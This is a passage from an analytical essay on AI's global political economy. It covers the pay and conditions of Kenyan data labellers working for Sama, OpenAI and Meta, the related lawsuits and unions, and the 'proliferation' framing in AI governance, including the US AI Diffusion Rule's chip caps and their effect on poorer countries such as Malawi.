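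Graham and colleagues had expected platforms to cut out middlemen, but found new ones. Clients choose workers with long records of good reviews, some of whom accept more work than they can do and pass it on. A Mauritian student in Kuala Lumpur offered to write an article for $15. The client instead hired someone for $23, who then offered her the job for $3.50. A middleman who checks quality and divides up a large project is useful, but this one kept 85 per cent of the price.

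For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied how these arrangements affect the data at three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina. They read 210 sets of instructions and held 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. The instructions fixed the categories that workers could use, so the data reflected the client's view of the world. Workers who doubted an instruction had good reason to follow it anyway, since they needed the income and a client could reject their work. A laboratory may therefore never learn that its labels make no sense from the workers best placed to notice.

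### Filtering text for OpenAI

The best-documented contracts are those between OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco company with offices in Kenya and Uganda. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. OpenAI wanted a program to detect hateful, violent and sexual text, partly so that ChatGPT would not repeat it to users. In late 2021 it signed three contracts worth about $200,000. About three dozen people in Kenya read and labelled passages of about 100 to more than 1,000 words, including graphic accounts of child abuse, torture and suicide. One worker described recurring visions of a scene he had read and called the work torture.

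OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the team, took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, and the people who checked their work took home up to $2. The workers received between 11 and 16 per cent of OpenAI's rate. Sama said the rest covered offices, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Because of these costs, and because take-home pay excludes tax, Sama's profit can't be calculated from these figures.

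Sama and the workers disagreed about most of the conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and managers refused one worker individual sessions | Individual and group sessions available at any time |
| Reason for ending the contracts | Bad publicity about Sama's work for Facebook | A request from OpenAI for illegal images |

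The workers' figures imply one passage every two to four minutes, while Sama's imply one every eight minutes. Sama would not say which jobs paid near the top of its range.

OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and counselling. Under this arrangement, OpenAI funded the work and Sama set the wages. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work. Paying workers an extra $1.50 an hour would have cost $24,000 and about doubled junior pay. A year later, OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion with investors.

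The work ended eight months early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories after the project began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Also in February, *Time* published Perrigo's investigation of Sama's moderators for Facebook, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. The image project and the investigation could both have influenced the decision.

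The labellers had not asked for this outcome. When managers said they wanted to protect staff from the material, one labeller replied that the job was "a way to provide for our families". Most moved to work that did not carry the monthly bonus of about $70 paid for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. A campaign that only persuades companies to stop buying such work can leave the workers poorer.

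### Pay compared with local jobs

Junior labellers on the OpenAI contracts took home slightly less than the $1.52 hourly minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist. The comparison is a little unfair to Sama, because the labellers' pay is counted after tax and minimum wages are normally stated before tax. It also leaves out the harm of the material the labellers had to read.

Platform workers sometimes did much better. Graham and colleagues met a Filipino man who had left a university post in mathematics and computer science to help websites rank higher in search results. He earned nearly three times his old salary while working under 30 hours a week. A Vietnamese bank accountant quit to label images and rank search results at $8 an hour, four times her old pay. Her client cut the rate to $6 and then ended the contract without warning, and she had to accept $4 elsewhere. For the same hours, that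 was still twice her bank salary, but she had no security and felt unable to ask for more. Graham and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the range of workers' experiences and did not measure how common each was.

In 2023, Fairwork found no evidence that Sama met any of its standards. It awarded Sama 5 points out of 10 after the company changed its policies, and 3 in 2025. By then Sama paid at least 30,805 shillings a month in Kenya (about $238), which was above the legal minimum but below independent estimates of what a family needs. Sama's own calculation of a living wage left out food for dependants. Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its offices or survey all staff, so Fairwork based its assessment partly on 32 interviews. Fairwork withholds a point when evidence is lacking, so a low score does not prove that conditions were bad in every respect.

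Sama's founder, Leila Janah, had argued that paying much more would "distort local labor markets", the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre reports. A country does lose something when a lecturer leaves a university to work on search rankings, but this concern applies to wages several times the local norm. It does little to justify paying someone in Nairobi about as much as a receptionist to read descriptions of torture.

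### What "extractive" means

In *Feeding the Machine* (2024), James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant call AI an "extraction machine". Drawing on more than a decade of interviews and fieldwork, they describe people across the industry, including a Ugandan who watches footage of drivers for signs of sleepiness, an Icelandic data-centre technician and a London engineer. The book connects jobs that most studies treat separately, but its portraits can't show how typical each person's experience is. Mohamed and colleagues had earlier classed data labelling as exploitation.

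"Extractive" can mean that the buyer pays too little. The workers' small share of $12.50 suggests this but does not prove it, because employing a labeller also means paying for a desk, a supervisor and an internet connection. Bargaining power is better evidence. When a client can halve a rate and the worker dares not object, the rate reflects the worker's alternatives more than the value of the work.

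The word also suggests a mine, which depletes a resource and leaves damage behind. Labelling images does not deplete a country's resources as mining copper does, but it can leave damage if workers become ill and local clinics and families have to care for them.

A third meaning of "extractive" is closest to Cardoso and Faletto's account of foreign-run enclaves, which leave little behind in the host country. Sama's clients and head office were abroad, and its Kenyan subsidiary was registered as an export processing zone company, a status that normally brings a ten-year exemption from corporate income tax. In this sense, how extractive data work is depends on what remains in the country when the client leaves, so higher wages alone would not make it less extractive.

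### A first rung or a dead end

Supporters of data work see it as a first step towards more skilled work. Their best precedent is India's software industry, where Indian companies began by supplying programmers for routine jobs abroad, took on more complex projects as clients came to trust them, and became large exporters under Indian ownership. Data work also reaches people whom other employers turn away. Graham and colleagues interviewed a Filipina who had left university when she became pregnant and spent seven years applying to call centres without getting an interview. She got her first professional job through a platform.

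David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kara Wahnschafft tested Sama's model with a randomised trial in Nairobi. Young people who received digital training and a referral for a job at Sama were later more likely to have work, and earned more, than those who received neither. This is good evidence that such a job can help the person who gets it, but it doesn't show whether Kenyan companies learned to do anything new.

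Amsden and Lall would have asked what workers learn about the rest of the process. Hyundai's engineers could learn from Mitsubishi's cars because they had whole cars to assemble and redesign, whereas a labeller often gets a single frame or paragraph. Several workers told Graham and colleagues that they did not know what their clients' businesses did, and a Vietnamese software tester's clients ignored her questions about the wider project. Some workers learned more, including a Kenyan who picked up currency trading from a client and considered trading for himself. A larger group did work that used only part of what they already knew. For *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) interviewed a moderator who had taught science at a university before joining Sama.

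Short contracts make learning even harder. As of October 2025, Sama gave none of its data workers a permanent contract, even after several years, so neither the company nor its workers had much reason to invest in long training. Anwar and Graham studied 65 digital workers in five African countries over four years and found that freedom to choose working hours often came with insecurity.

The Indian precedent therefore depends on conditions that most data work lacks. India had many trained engineers, and its companies dealt directly with clients and owned what they built. A Kenyan labelling company that sold to local hospitals and kept its own data and software would have a better chance of moving into higher-value work than a foreign company's annotation centre. Agencies that promote "digital jobs" usually count only the jobs, so they cannot distinguish between the two.

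### Courts and unions in Kenya

Workers in Kenya have gone to court to try to change the terms of their work. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta, the owner of Facebook. He argued that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour and that bringing recruits from other African countries under false pretences was human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

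A larger group of moderators sued in March 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and a rival firm, Majorel, took over. They alleged that their dismissal was unlawful and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them. Meta replied that it was not based in Kenya and had never employed them. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the case. The Court of Appeal upheld Kenyan jurisdiction in September 2024. Lawyers later filed medical reports of post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. A doctor examined them for the lawsuit and had no comparison group, so the reports are strong evidence of illness among the claimants but do not show how common it is among content moderators in general.

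In May 2023 more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, ChatGPT and TikTok voted to form a union. Kenyan data workers have since founded the Data Labelers Association and other groups. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has confirmed that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. Graham and colleagues had earlier found almost no collective action among platform workers, who saw one another as competitors. Workers who share an office in Nairobi can organise far more easily than strangers in different countries bidding for the same task.

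Kenya's government has reasons to side with the companies. A bill introduced in 2024 could limit companies' liability for the treatment of outsourced workers. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the 35 technology workers who challenged it in court said that the president had publicly promised to protect Sama from lawsuits and that a parliamentary leader had confirmed threats by companies to withdraw their investments. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that a government eager for outsourcing jobs has in effect taken Meta's side.

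The threat to leave was believable. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Journalists had just revealed that Sama's staff were labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, including images of people in bathrooms and of their bank cards (HapaKenya, 2026). The campaign group Equidem, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accused Meta of cutting ties to evade responsibility. In November Sama told creditors that it was closing and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). The lost contract probably mattered too, since the April redundancies covered about a third of its Kenyan staff.

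Sama's closure makes Meta's liability more important. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni describes a claim worth about $28 million, seven times the $3.9 million moderation contract that Sama gave up in 2023. A court may award far less, but a contractor earning its margins on contracts of that size could not pay even a small part of the claim. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that supports the workers, has called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, Ngugi (2026) describes Meta's responsibility for people it never formally employed as still in dispute in November 2026.

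A ruling against Meta could protect workers or drive contracts to a country with weaker courts. The Group of 77 faced the same problem over technology licences in the 1970s. A possible answer in both cases is a common set of rules across the competing countries.

### When models do the labelling

Software has taken over much of the simplest work. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and about thirty times cheaper. Anthropic had shown in 2022 that a model could use a written list of principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful, a task that companies had given to people.

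Demand has shifted towards specialists. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and announced that it would hire many more experts in subjects such as medicine and finance. Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts for AI laboratories, said that year that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Three hours' pay at that rate would exceed Sama's minimum monthly salary in Kenya.

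Gray and Suri were right that new tasks would replace old ones, but the new tasks often go to different people. A Kenyan doctor could correct a model's medical answers, and might do it for less than an American doctor, but might also have trouble getting hired. One Nairobi writer told Graham and colleagues that he had to hide where he lived to get work, and many of his clients believed he was in Australia.

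Clients also leave for reasons unrelated to automation. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI ended its work with the labelling company Scale AI in June 2025, days after Meta invested billions in Scale, although OpenAI had already been reducing its use of the company. Scale's platform Remotasks had abruptly withdrawn from Kenya the year before. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* observes that the Kenyan industry depends on a handful of American clients. This resembles the reliance on one or two crops that worried Prebisch, although a coffee grower who lost a buyer could sell the harvest to someone else.

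### Labour hidden inside "data"

Early AI governance researchers often analysed AI progress in terms of inputs such as computing power, data and talent, which usually meant researchers and engineers. They treated data mainly as something companies collect from users. Dafoe, for example, explained that a popular service improves because its customers generate data, and Ding's 2018 report for FHI used a country's share of the world's mobile phone users to estimate its access to data. This approach overlooked data labellers in cities such as Nairobi, who were not classed as talent and whose work was counted only as part of the finished data.

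Companies did little to make the work visible. OpenAI does not name the firms it outsources to. The Partnership on AI, an industry coalition that includes OpenAI, has suggested that companies may hide their dependence on this labour when they celebrate AI's efficiency.

Data labelling was also cheap, and labellers were plentiful. If Kenya had refused to supply them, the Philippines or India could have. Researchers predicting which country will lead in AI look for scarce inputs, so a forecast of AI progress could reasonably leave labellers out. Omitting them was a worse choice in an agenda that also asked who would gain from AI, since labellers were among the first people in poorer countries to earn a living from it.

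This labour was also relevant to the field's own concerns. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about extreme risks, published the method of training AI on human preferences that later shaped ChatGPT. They presented it as a way to give AI goals that are hard to write down, and paid contractors to compare short clips of a program playing video games. The quality of such comparisons depends on how much time the contractors have and whether they can question an instruction. Working conditions can therefore affect safety, and critics later used this argument to call for stronger rights for labellers.

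## Proliferation as a named policy problem, from 2023

The 2021 list of research ideas mentioned "proliferation" only in passing, in an entry on chips. Two years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) used the word to name a problem for governments to solve, and argued that self-regulation by companies would not be enough for the most capable AI models. The paper's 24 contributors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, all in the United States, Britain or Canada. Its corresponding authors were Markus Anderljung, who had co-edited the 2021 list, and Anton Korinek, who had warned that same year that AI could make poor countries poorer.

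### How a model gets away from its developer

Anderljung and colleagues wrote about "frontier" models, general-purpose models so capable that they might endanger public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They saw three difficulties in regulating these models. A developer may not know everything a model can do when releasing it. Determined users may get around the safeguards. The model may also spread to people whom no regulator can reach, which they called "the proliferation problem".

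The concern about proliferation starts from cost. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, but running a finished model was far cheaper, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. A model can spread because its developer publishes the parameters, a rival reproduces it, or someone steals it, possibly before release. Developers cannot recall a published model, so it is more dangerous not to know what it can do. Users might discover a year later, for example, that it can design a pathogen.

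In February 2023, for example, Meta gave the parameters of LLaMA, a language model, to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Researchers at Stanford then used LLaMA and sample answers from an OpenAI model to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues also listed OpenFold, a free reproduction of DeepMind's protein-folding program, and Gopher, a language model that DeepMind developed seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

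The paper's examples of proliferation include a leak, a scientific replication and a competitor's product, which have little in common except that each gives more people the capability. The paper acknowledges that some of these examples may be harmless or even useful. None of them involves a poorer country. The distrust is of diffusion in general, though only of the strongest models. The word "proliferation" covers a laboratory in London catching up with one in San Francisco, and the feared users, criminals and "adversary governments", could be anywhere.

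The paper also qualifies its distrust of open release, which it describes as potentially "an important public good" because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models. It proposes holding back only potentially dangerous capabilities, and only until developers can release them safely, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix. But manufacturers can usually fix a flaw within months, whereas nobody may ever find a fix for a published model that can help design a pathogen. A temporary restriction could then become permanent, and a hospital that wanted its own copy would not know when to expect one.

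*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), a paper on risk management inside companies, also uses the label, listing the proliferation problem among five challenges for governing frontier AI.

### Nuclear treaties as a model

Other writers borrowed nuclear diplomacy's institutions as well as its vocabulary. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found nuclear models especially common in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security. In 2023, for instance, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

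Cullen O'Keefe, who had contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of essential inputs, especially chips, to states that did not join. The promise to share benefits brings the proposal closer to the original nuclear bargain, in which Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to peaceful technology. It also repeats that bargain's weakness, because a poorer country would have to join on terms that others had largely written or go without chips.

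Hatz notes that relying on a "club" of technologically advanced states risks dividing the world into ranks, a complaint that critics also make about nuclear controls. She cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and inferred that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because knowing about past failures helps people avoid repeating them. That argument holds only if researchers study how the nuclear bargain looked to the countries that had to ask for technology.

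The most prominent proposal appeared in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data-labelling company Scale AI. They expected great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aimed at dominance. They did not think threats would work on "rogue actors", which they defined as terrorist groups and small pariah states, so governments would have to limit what those actors could do.

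To that end, they wanted states to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". An exporter would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and would have to report resales. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could estimate their location from the time that signals take to reach known landmarks, and switch off if they were taken to a country where they weren't permitted. Governments would also agree never to publish the parameters of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

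The strategy treats hostile states differently according to their size. It deters large ones and invites them to cooperate, but denies small ones the technology. This does not amount to treating poverty as a threat, since an ordinary poor country is not a pariah state. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were states that agreed to forgo weapons of their own, partly in return for peaceful technology, but the paper describes the treaty as an agreement that united powers to keep fissile material from terrorists.

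### Allies, quotas and embargoes

The American government had already turned the idea into law. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The title uses the neutral word "diffusion," but in the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, officials explained that they wanted to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest groups of chips.

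In the opening of the rule, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials warned that advanced models might help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. They also expected AI to improve access to health care, education and food, but "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions".

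The rule divided the world into three groups, as the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows.

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Parameters of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Norway, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | No national cap | No licence needed if security conditions are met |
| Most other countries | Malawi, India, Brazil, Switzerland, Singapore | A national cap for 2025 to 2027 | Refusal expected for companies based there |
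| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, North Korea, Sudan | Refusal expected | Refusal expected |

The cap was 790 million units of processing performance, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double it by giving the United States security assurances. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a single buyer could also get about 1,700 chips without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. The rule renewed that allowance every year.

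Companies could apply for special approval to exceed the limits. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), a company such as G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, would have to commit to security measures and promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. A data centre needed a windowless server area, certification under an American government standard, and either constant patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. An approved company from a capped country also needed an arrangement between its government and the United States.

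American and allied companies also faced limits on where they could place their computing power. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objects to a clause that barred an approved company from placing more than 7 per cent of its computing power in any one country outside the favoured group, or more than 25 per cent in all of those countries combined. An approved cloud company would therefore have had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in 19 rich economies, regardless of demand elsewhere.

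### What the cap meant for Malawi

The World Bank then classed 26 countries as low-income (listed in IMU's *ICME-IMEC 2025 List of Low and Middle Income Countries*), and none was in the favoured group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024) lists nine of them as embargoed: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Syria. The other 17, including Malawi, Rwanda, Uganda, Mozambique and Mali, faced the cap. Ethiopia's place among the 17 is doubtful, because Caltech's *DDTC Country Policies and Embargoes* lists it as under a State Department arms embargo, and the department's list overrides the bureau's.

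The cap was too high to affect Malawi soon. At about $25,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.25 billion, roughly a tenth of the country's annual output. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 70 megawatts, more than a tenth of its generating capacity. A hospital running a medium-sized open-weight model would need one server with perhaps eight chips, and the yearly allowance of 1,700 chips would have covered more than 200 such servers. The hospital would have had to sign a certificate but would not have needed a licence.

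The restriction on closed models was also less severe in practice than it looks. A Malawian company could not expect to receive the parameters of the strongest closed models, but the rule did not stop a clinic from using those models over the internet. The rule also exempted published models.

The cap mattered more in countries with the money and electricity to build large data centres. It did not vary with population, so Luxembourg could have had one chip for every 14 people and India one for every 29,000. In 2024, Microsoft and G42 had announced a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya with a first phase of 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 chips. It might have gone ahead with special approval, but officials in Washington would have made that decision. A capped country could not be sure that approval would come or that the cap would rise after 2027, and investors dislike such uncertainty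 even when a country is far below its cap.

### Did the rule single out poorer countries?

The framework is the most open to the charge of singling out countries, because it names them. The outcome changes completely if Malawi is replaced with Norway. The contrast is sharper under the clause on parameters. A Norwegian company could have kept one of the strongest closed models in a secure data centre in Malawi without a licence, while a Malawian company with the same building, guards and software should have expected a refusal.

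The rule put Switzerland in the same capped group as Malawi, along with Austria, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. All 18 favoured partners were rich, but wealth was not enough to qualify. Most were military allies of the United States or important to the supply of chips. The rule therefore separated trusted partners from all other countries, including every poor one.

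Officials worried that chips sold to capped countries would end up in China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that each new foreign data centre gives smugglers another opportunity, and that some places with cheap power are hard to protect from Beijing's influence. On this reasoning, the danger was that chips could reach a rival through Malawi, not that Malawi would use AI itself. That is less insulting than the charge suggests, but it still left Malawi's access dependent on a quarrel between two other countries.

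The framework is strong evidence of unequal treatment by nationality, but it does little to show a belief that poor countries are dangerous. It also shows how a general worry about diffusion can become a ranking of countries once a government has to write rules. Officials could not check every buyer's intentions, so they used the buyer's country as a substitute.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces the focus on chips partly to Ben Buchanan, who had argued that computing power gave the United States a lasting advantage because the country could control exports of advanced chips. Buchanan made that argument at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and he was the White House's adviser on AI when the rule appeared. The 2021 list had summarised the center's work on chips. The Oxford agendas did not propose the three groups, but people from neighbouring institutions helped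 bring the underlying reasoning into government.

### From quotas to export promotion

The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The department did not mention the effect on development. Since the caps never took effect, no one can measure whether they would have held any country back.

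The bureau told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. Older controls stayed in place. They require licences mainly for countries under arms embargoes or on other security lists. Malawi is on none of those lists, so its buyers again faced the same rules as before January.

US policy then moved towards increasing AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* says the aim is for American technologies, standards and governance models to be "adopted worldwide". Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* dates the programme's start to October and adds a second aim, to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from America's adversaries. In December the administration also let Nvidia sell one of its high-end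 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue, as Gupta and Reddie recount.

By early 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing new rules. It promised not to revive the old framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" (Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes one idea under which anyone buying more than 200,000 chips might have to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. This threshold is four times the old national cap, so no low-income country is likely to reach it soon.

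With the limit on quantity gone, a poorer country has to consider the terms on which it buys. A package of chips, models and applications from one country may be the quickest way to start using AI, but it may be hard to leave. A ministry that buys everything together also learns little about how to choose or adapt the parts. Lall's work supports a similar distinction between buying a working factory and learning to run one.

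### Is AI enough like uranium?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear technology for three reasons. AI is useful across the whole economy, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has no ingredient that governments can control as they control plutonium and enriched uranium. The value of AI also rises gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

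The point about usefulness matters most for poorer countries. A country that cannot buy a reactor can burn gas or build a dam, but one that cannot get a general-purpose technology loses a little in almost every industry. Comin and Mestieri model how these losses add up. The same restriction therefore does more economic harm when applied to AI than to reactors, and its supporters need a correspondingly larger gain in safety to justify it.

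The claim about ingredients is only partly right. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, so governments have more control over chips than over almost any other part of AI. AI Frontiers accepts this but expects that control to be temporary. It points to large-scale chip smuggling into China, methods that need fewer chips, and the incentive that export controls give other countries to make their own. On this view, export controls delay proliferation, and what matters is how governments use the delay.

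The argument about gradual value is weakest for the dangers that most worry Hendrycks and colleagues. For ordinary business or military uses, a slightly better model is slightly more useful. But a model that can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen may cross a threshold by enabling an attack that was impossible before. The essay treats such help with weapons as a serious but uncertain risk. It recommends standards bodies and sectoral regulators, such as those for medicines and aviation, which could check that the hospital's diagnostic tool works but would do little about a criminal using a downloaded model at home.

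### "Enforced technological underdevelopment"

Gupta and Reddie, both at Berkeley, attack the controls on different grounds. The "mirage" of their title is the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the computing power used to build it. Some military applications do not require a large data centre. Ukrainian forces, they note, use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, running on hardware about 14 times less powerful than one high-end Nvidia chip. A developer in China assembled images to train software to find radar and missile components on American and allied warships.

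Hendrycks and colleagues defend the focus on chips by citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used in training and scores on standard tests. More computing power does make general models better at most things, including some dangerous ones, and chip controls address that danger. But they miss small specialised systems, which can still be deadly.

Gupta and Reddie's sharpest criticism is that security through scarcity means "enforced technological underdevelopment" for countries in the Global South, a description for which they cite another work. High thresholds hinder local developers, who must then rent software and computing power from Northern companies. Meanwhile, people in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America face surveillance tools that their governments already import. These tools don't need a large language model, so controls designed around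 frontier models don't cover them.

The phrase recalls Frank, but the mechanism is nearly the opposite. Frank blamed close ties with rich countries, while Gupta and Reddie blame a denial of technology that leaves only dependent ties. They don't estimate how many local developers the thresholds would have stopped. In Malawi in 2025 the number was probably zero, because developers would have run short of money, electricity and engineers long before they reached the cap. The charge is more convincing for India or Brazil, and for poorer countries it describes a problem that could arise in later decades.

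Their own remedy would also leave some restrictions in place. They would define weaponisation by what people intend and what a system can do, and they count a model that can design new pathogens or find unknown software flaws as weaponised whatever its developer intended. By that standard, the strongest general models are the first candidates for control. The definition would shift attention from the country where a chip is going to what a particular model can do. That would be fairer to the hospital in Malawi, but it would not give governments a way to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

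### The case for restriction, and who receives protection

The case for restriction became much stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Someone who learns of a flaw before the manufacturer can often break into every computer that has it. If a model can find such flaws cheaply, a small criminal group could do work that once required an intelligence agency.

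Poorer countries have good reason to fear the proliferation of AI that can aid cyberattacks. In 2022 ransomware attacks disrupted Costa Rica's finance ministry so badly that the president declared a national emergency, and another attack forced the public health service to shut down its computer systems. In February 2024 Malawi stopped issuing passports after what its president told parliament was a cyberattack by hackers demanding a ransom. None of these attacks depended on advanced AI. A ministry with old software and few security staff cannot respond quickly, and the attacker can be on another continent.

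Biological risks follow a similar pattern, because a country with few doctors and laboratories would struggle to detect and contain an engineered disease. The strongest case for limiting the release of dangerous models therefore rests partly on protecting the Global South. Malawi's government, for example, could support such limits without accepting that its own citizens are a threat.

This argument justifies delaying the publication of a model that can break into computers much better than it justifies limiting the number of chips in Malawi. The delay protects Malawi from attackers everywhere. Those attackers would mostly use computers in other countries, so the chip limit would stop almost none of them, and it might leave Malawi with less computing power for its own defence.

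Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws first. The launch partners it named, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, were all based in the United States, with no African, Latin American or South Asian institution among them. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access, so the named partners are only part of the group.

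Starting with those companies makes sense because when Microsoft or Google repairs its software, a clinic in Malawi can install the same update as a bank in New York. But a partner in California will not examine a passport system that a contractor built for one government, or a mobile-money service used in two countries. Updates can also increase the danger for anyone slow to install them, because attackers study each one to learn which flaw it fixes.

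Restricted release therefore gives poorer countries some protection but leaves them dependent on others to decide what is protected. A developer could reduce that dependence by admitting a regional security team to the programme, or by paying a trusted company to test public systems in countries without such a team. Both options would be cheap compared with building a model, and the developer would not have to hand over the parameters.

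### What open-weight models do to the controls

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, a week after the American government announced its three groups. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models of the time, and anyone could download it. Gupta and Reddie note that DeepSeek trained it on chips that complied with American export controls. The company also published smaller versions that could run on a single computer.

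The framework had allowed for such releases. It exempted models with published parameters and any closed model less capable than the best of these. Each stronger open-weight model, even one from China, would thus have reduced the number of closed models under control. The American government could keep a capability from a company in Malawi only until a developer in any country published a model that had it.

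People in poorer countries have taken up Chinese models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. Most of that use probably came from the company's free chatbot, which sends questions to DeepSeek's own computers. The chatbot gives people access without the independence they would have with a downloaded copy.

Open-weight models have made restrictions on closed models largely irrelevant to the hospital in Malawi. The hospital needs a reliable model in its patients' languages far more than it needs the most powerful one, and it can adapt a downloaded model without asking permission. For a security official, open-weight models have weakened the restrictions without making them pointless. These models have tended to trail the best closed ones by months, which in cybersecurity is long enough to fix many flaws. But the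 delay protects only organisations that use it to install the fixes, and many of the weakest have nobody to do that.

Chip controls also still have some effect when models are free to download. Running a model takes hardware, so the number of chips in a country limits how many people the model can serve there at once and whether local engineers can train large models. That limit would affect an Indian company with a hundred million customers much sooner than a hospital with one server.

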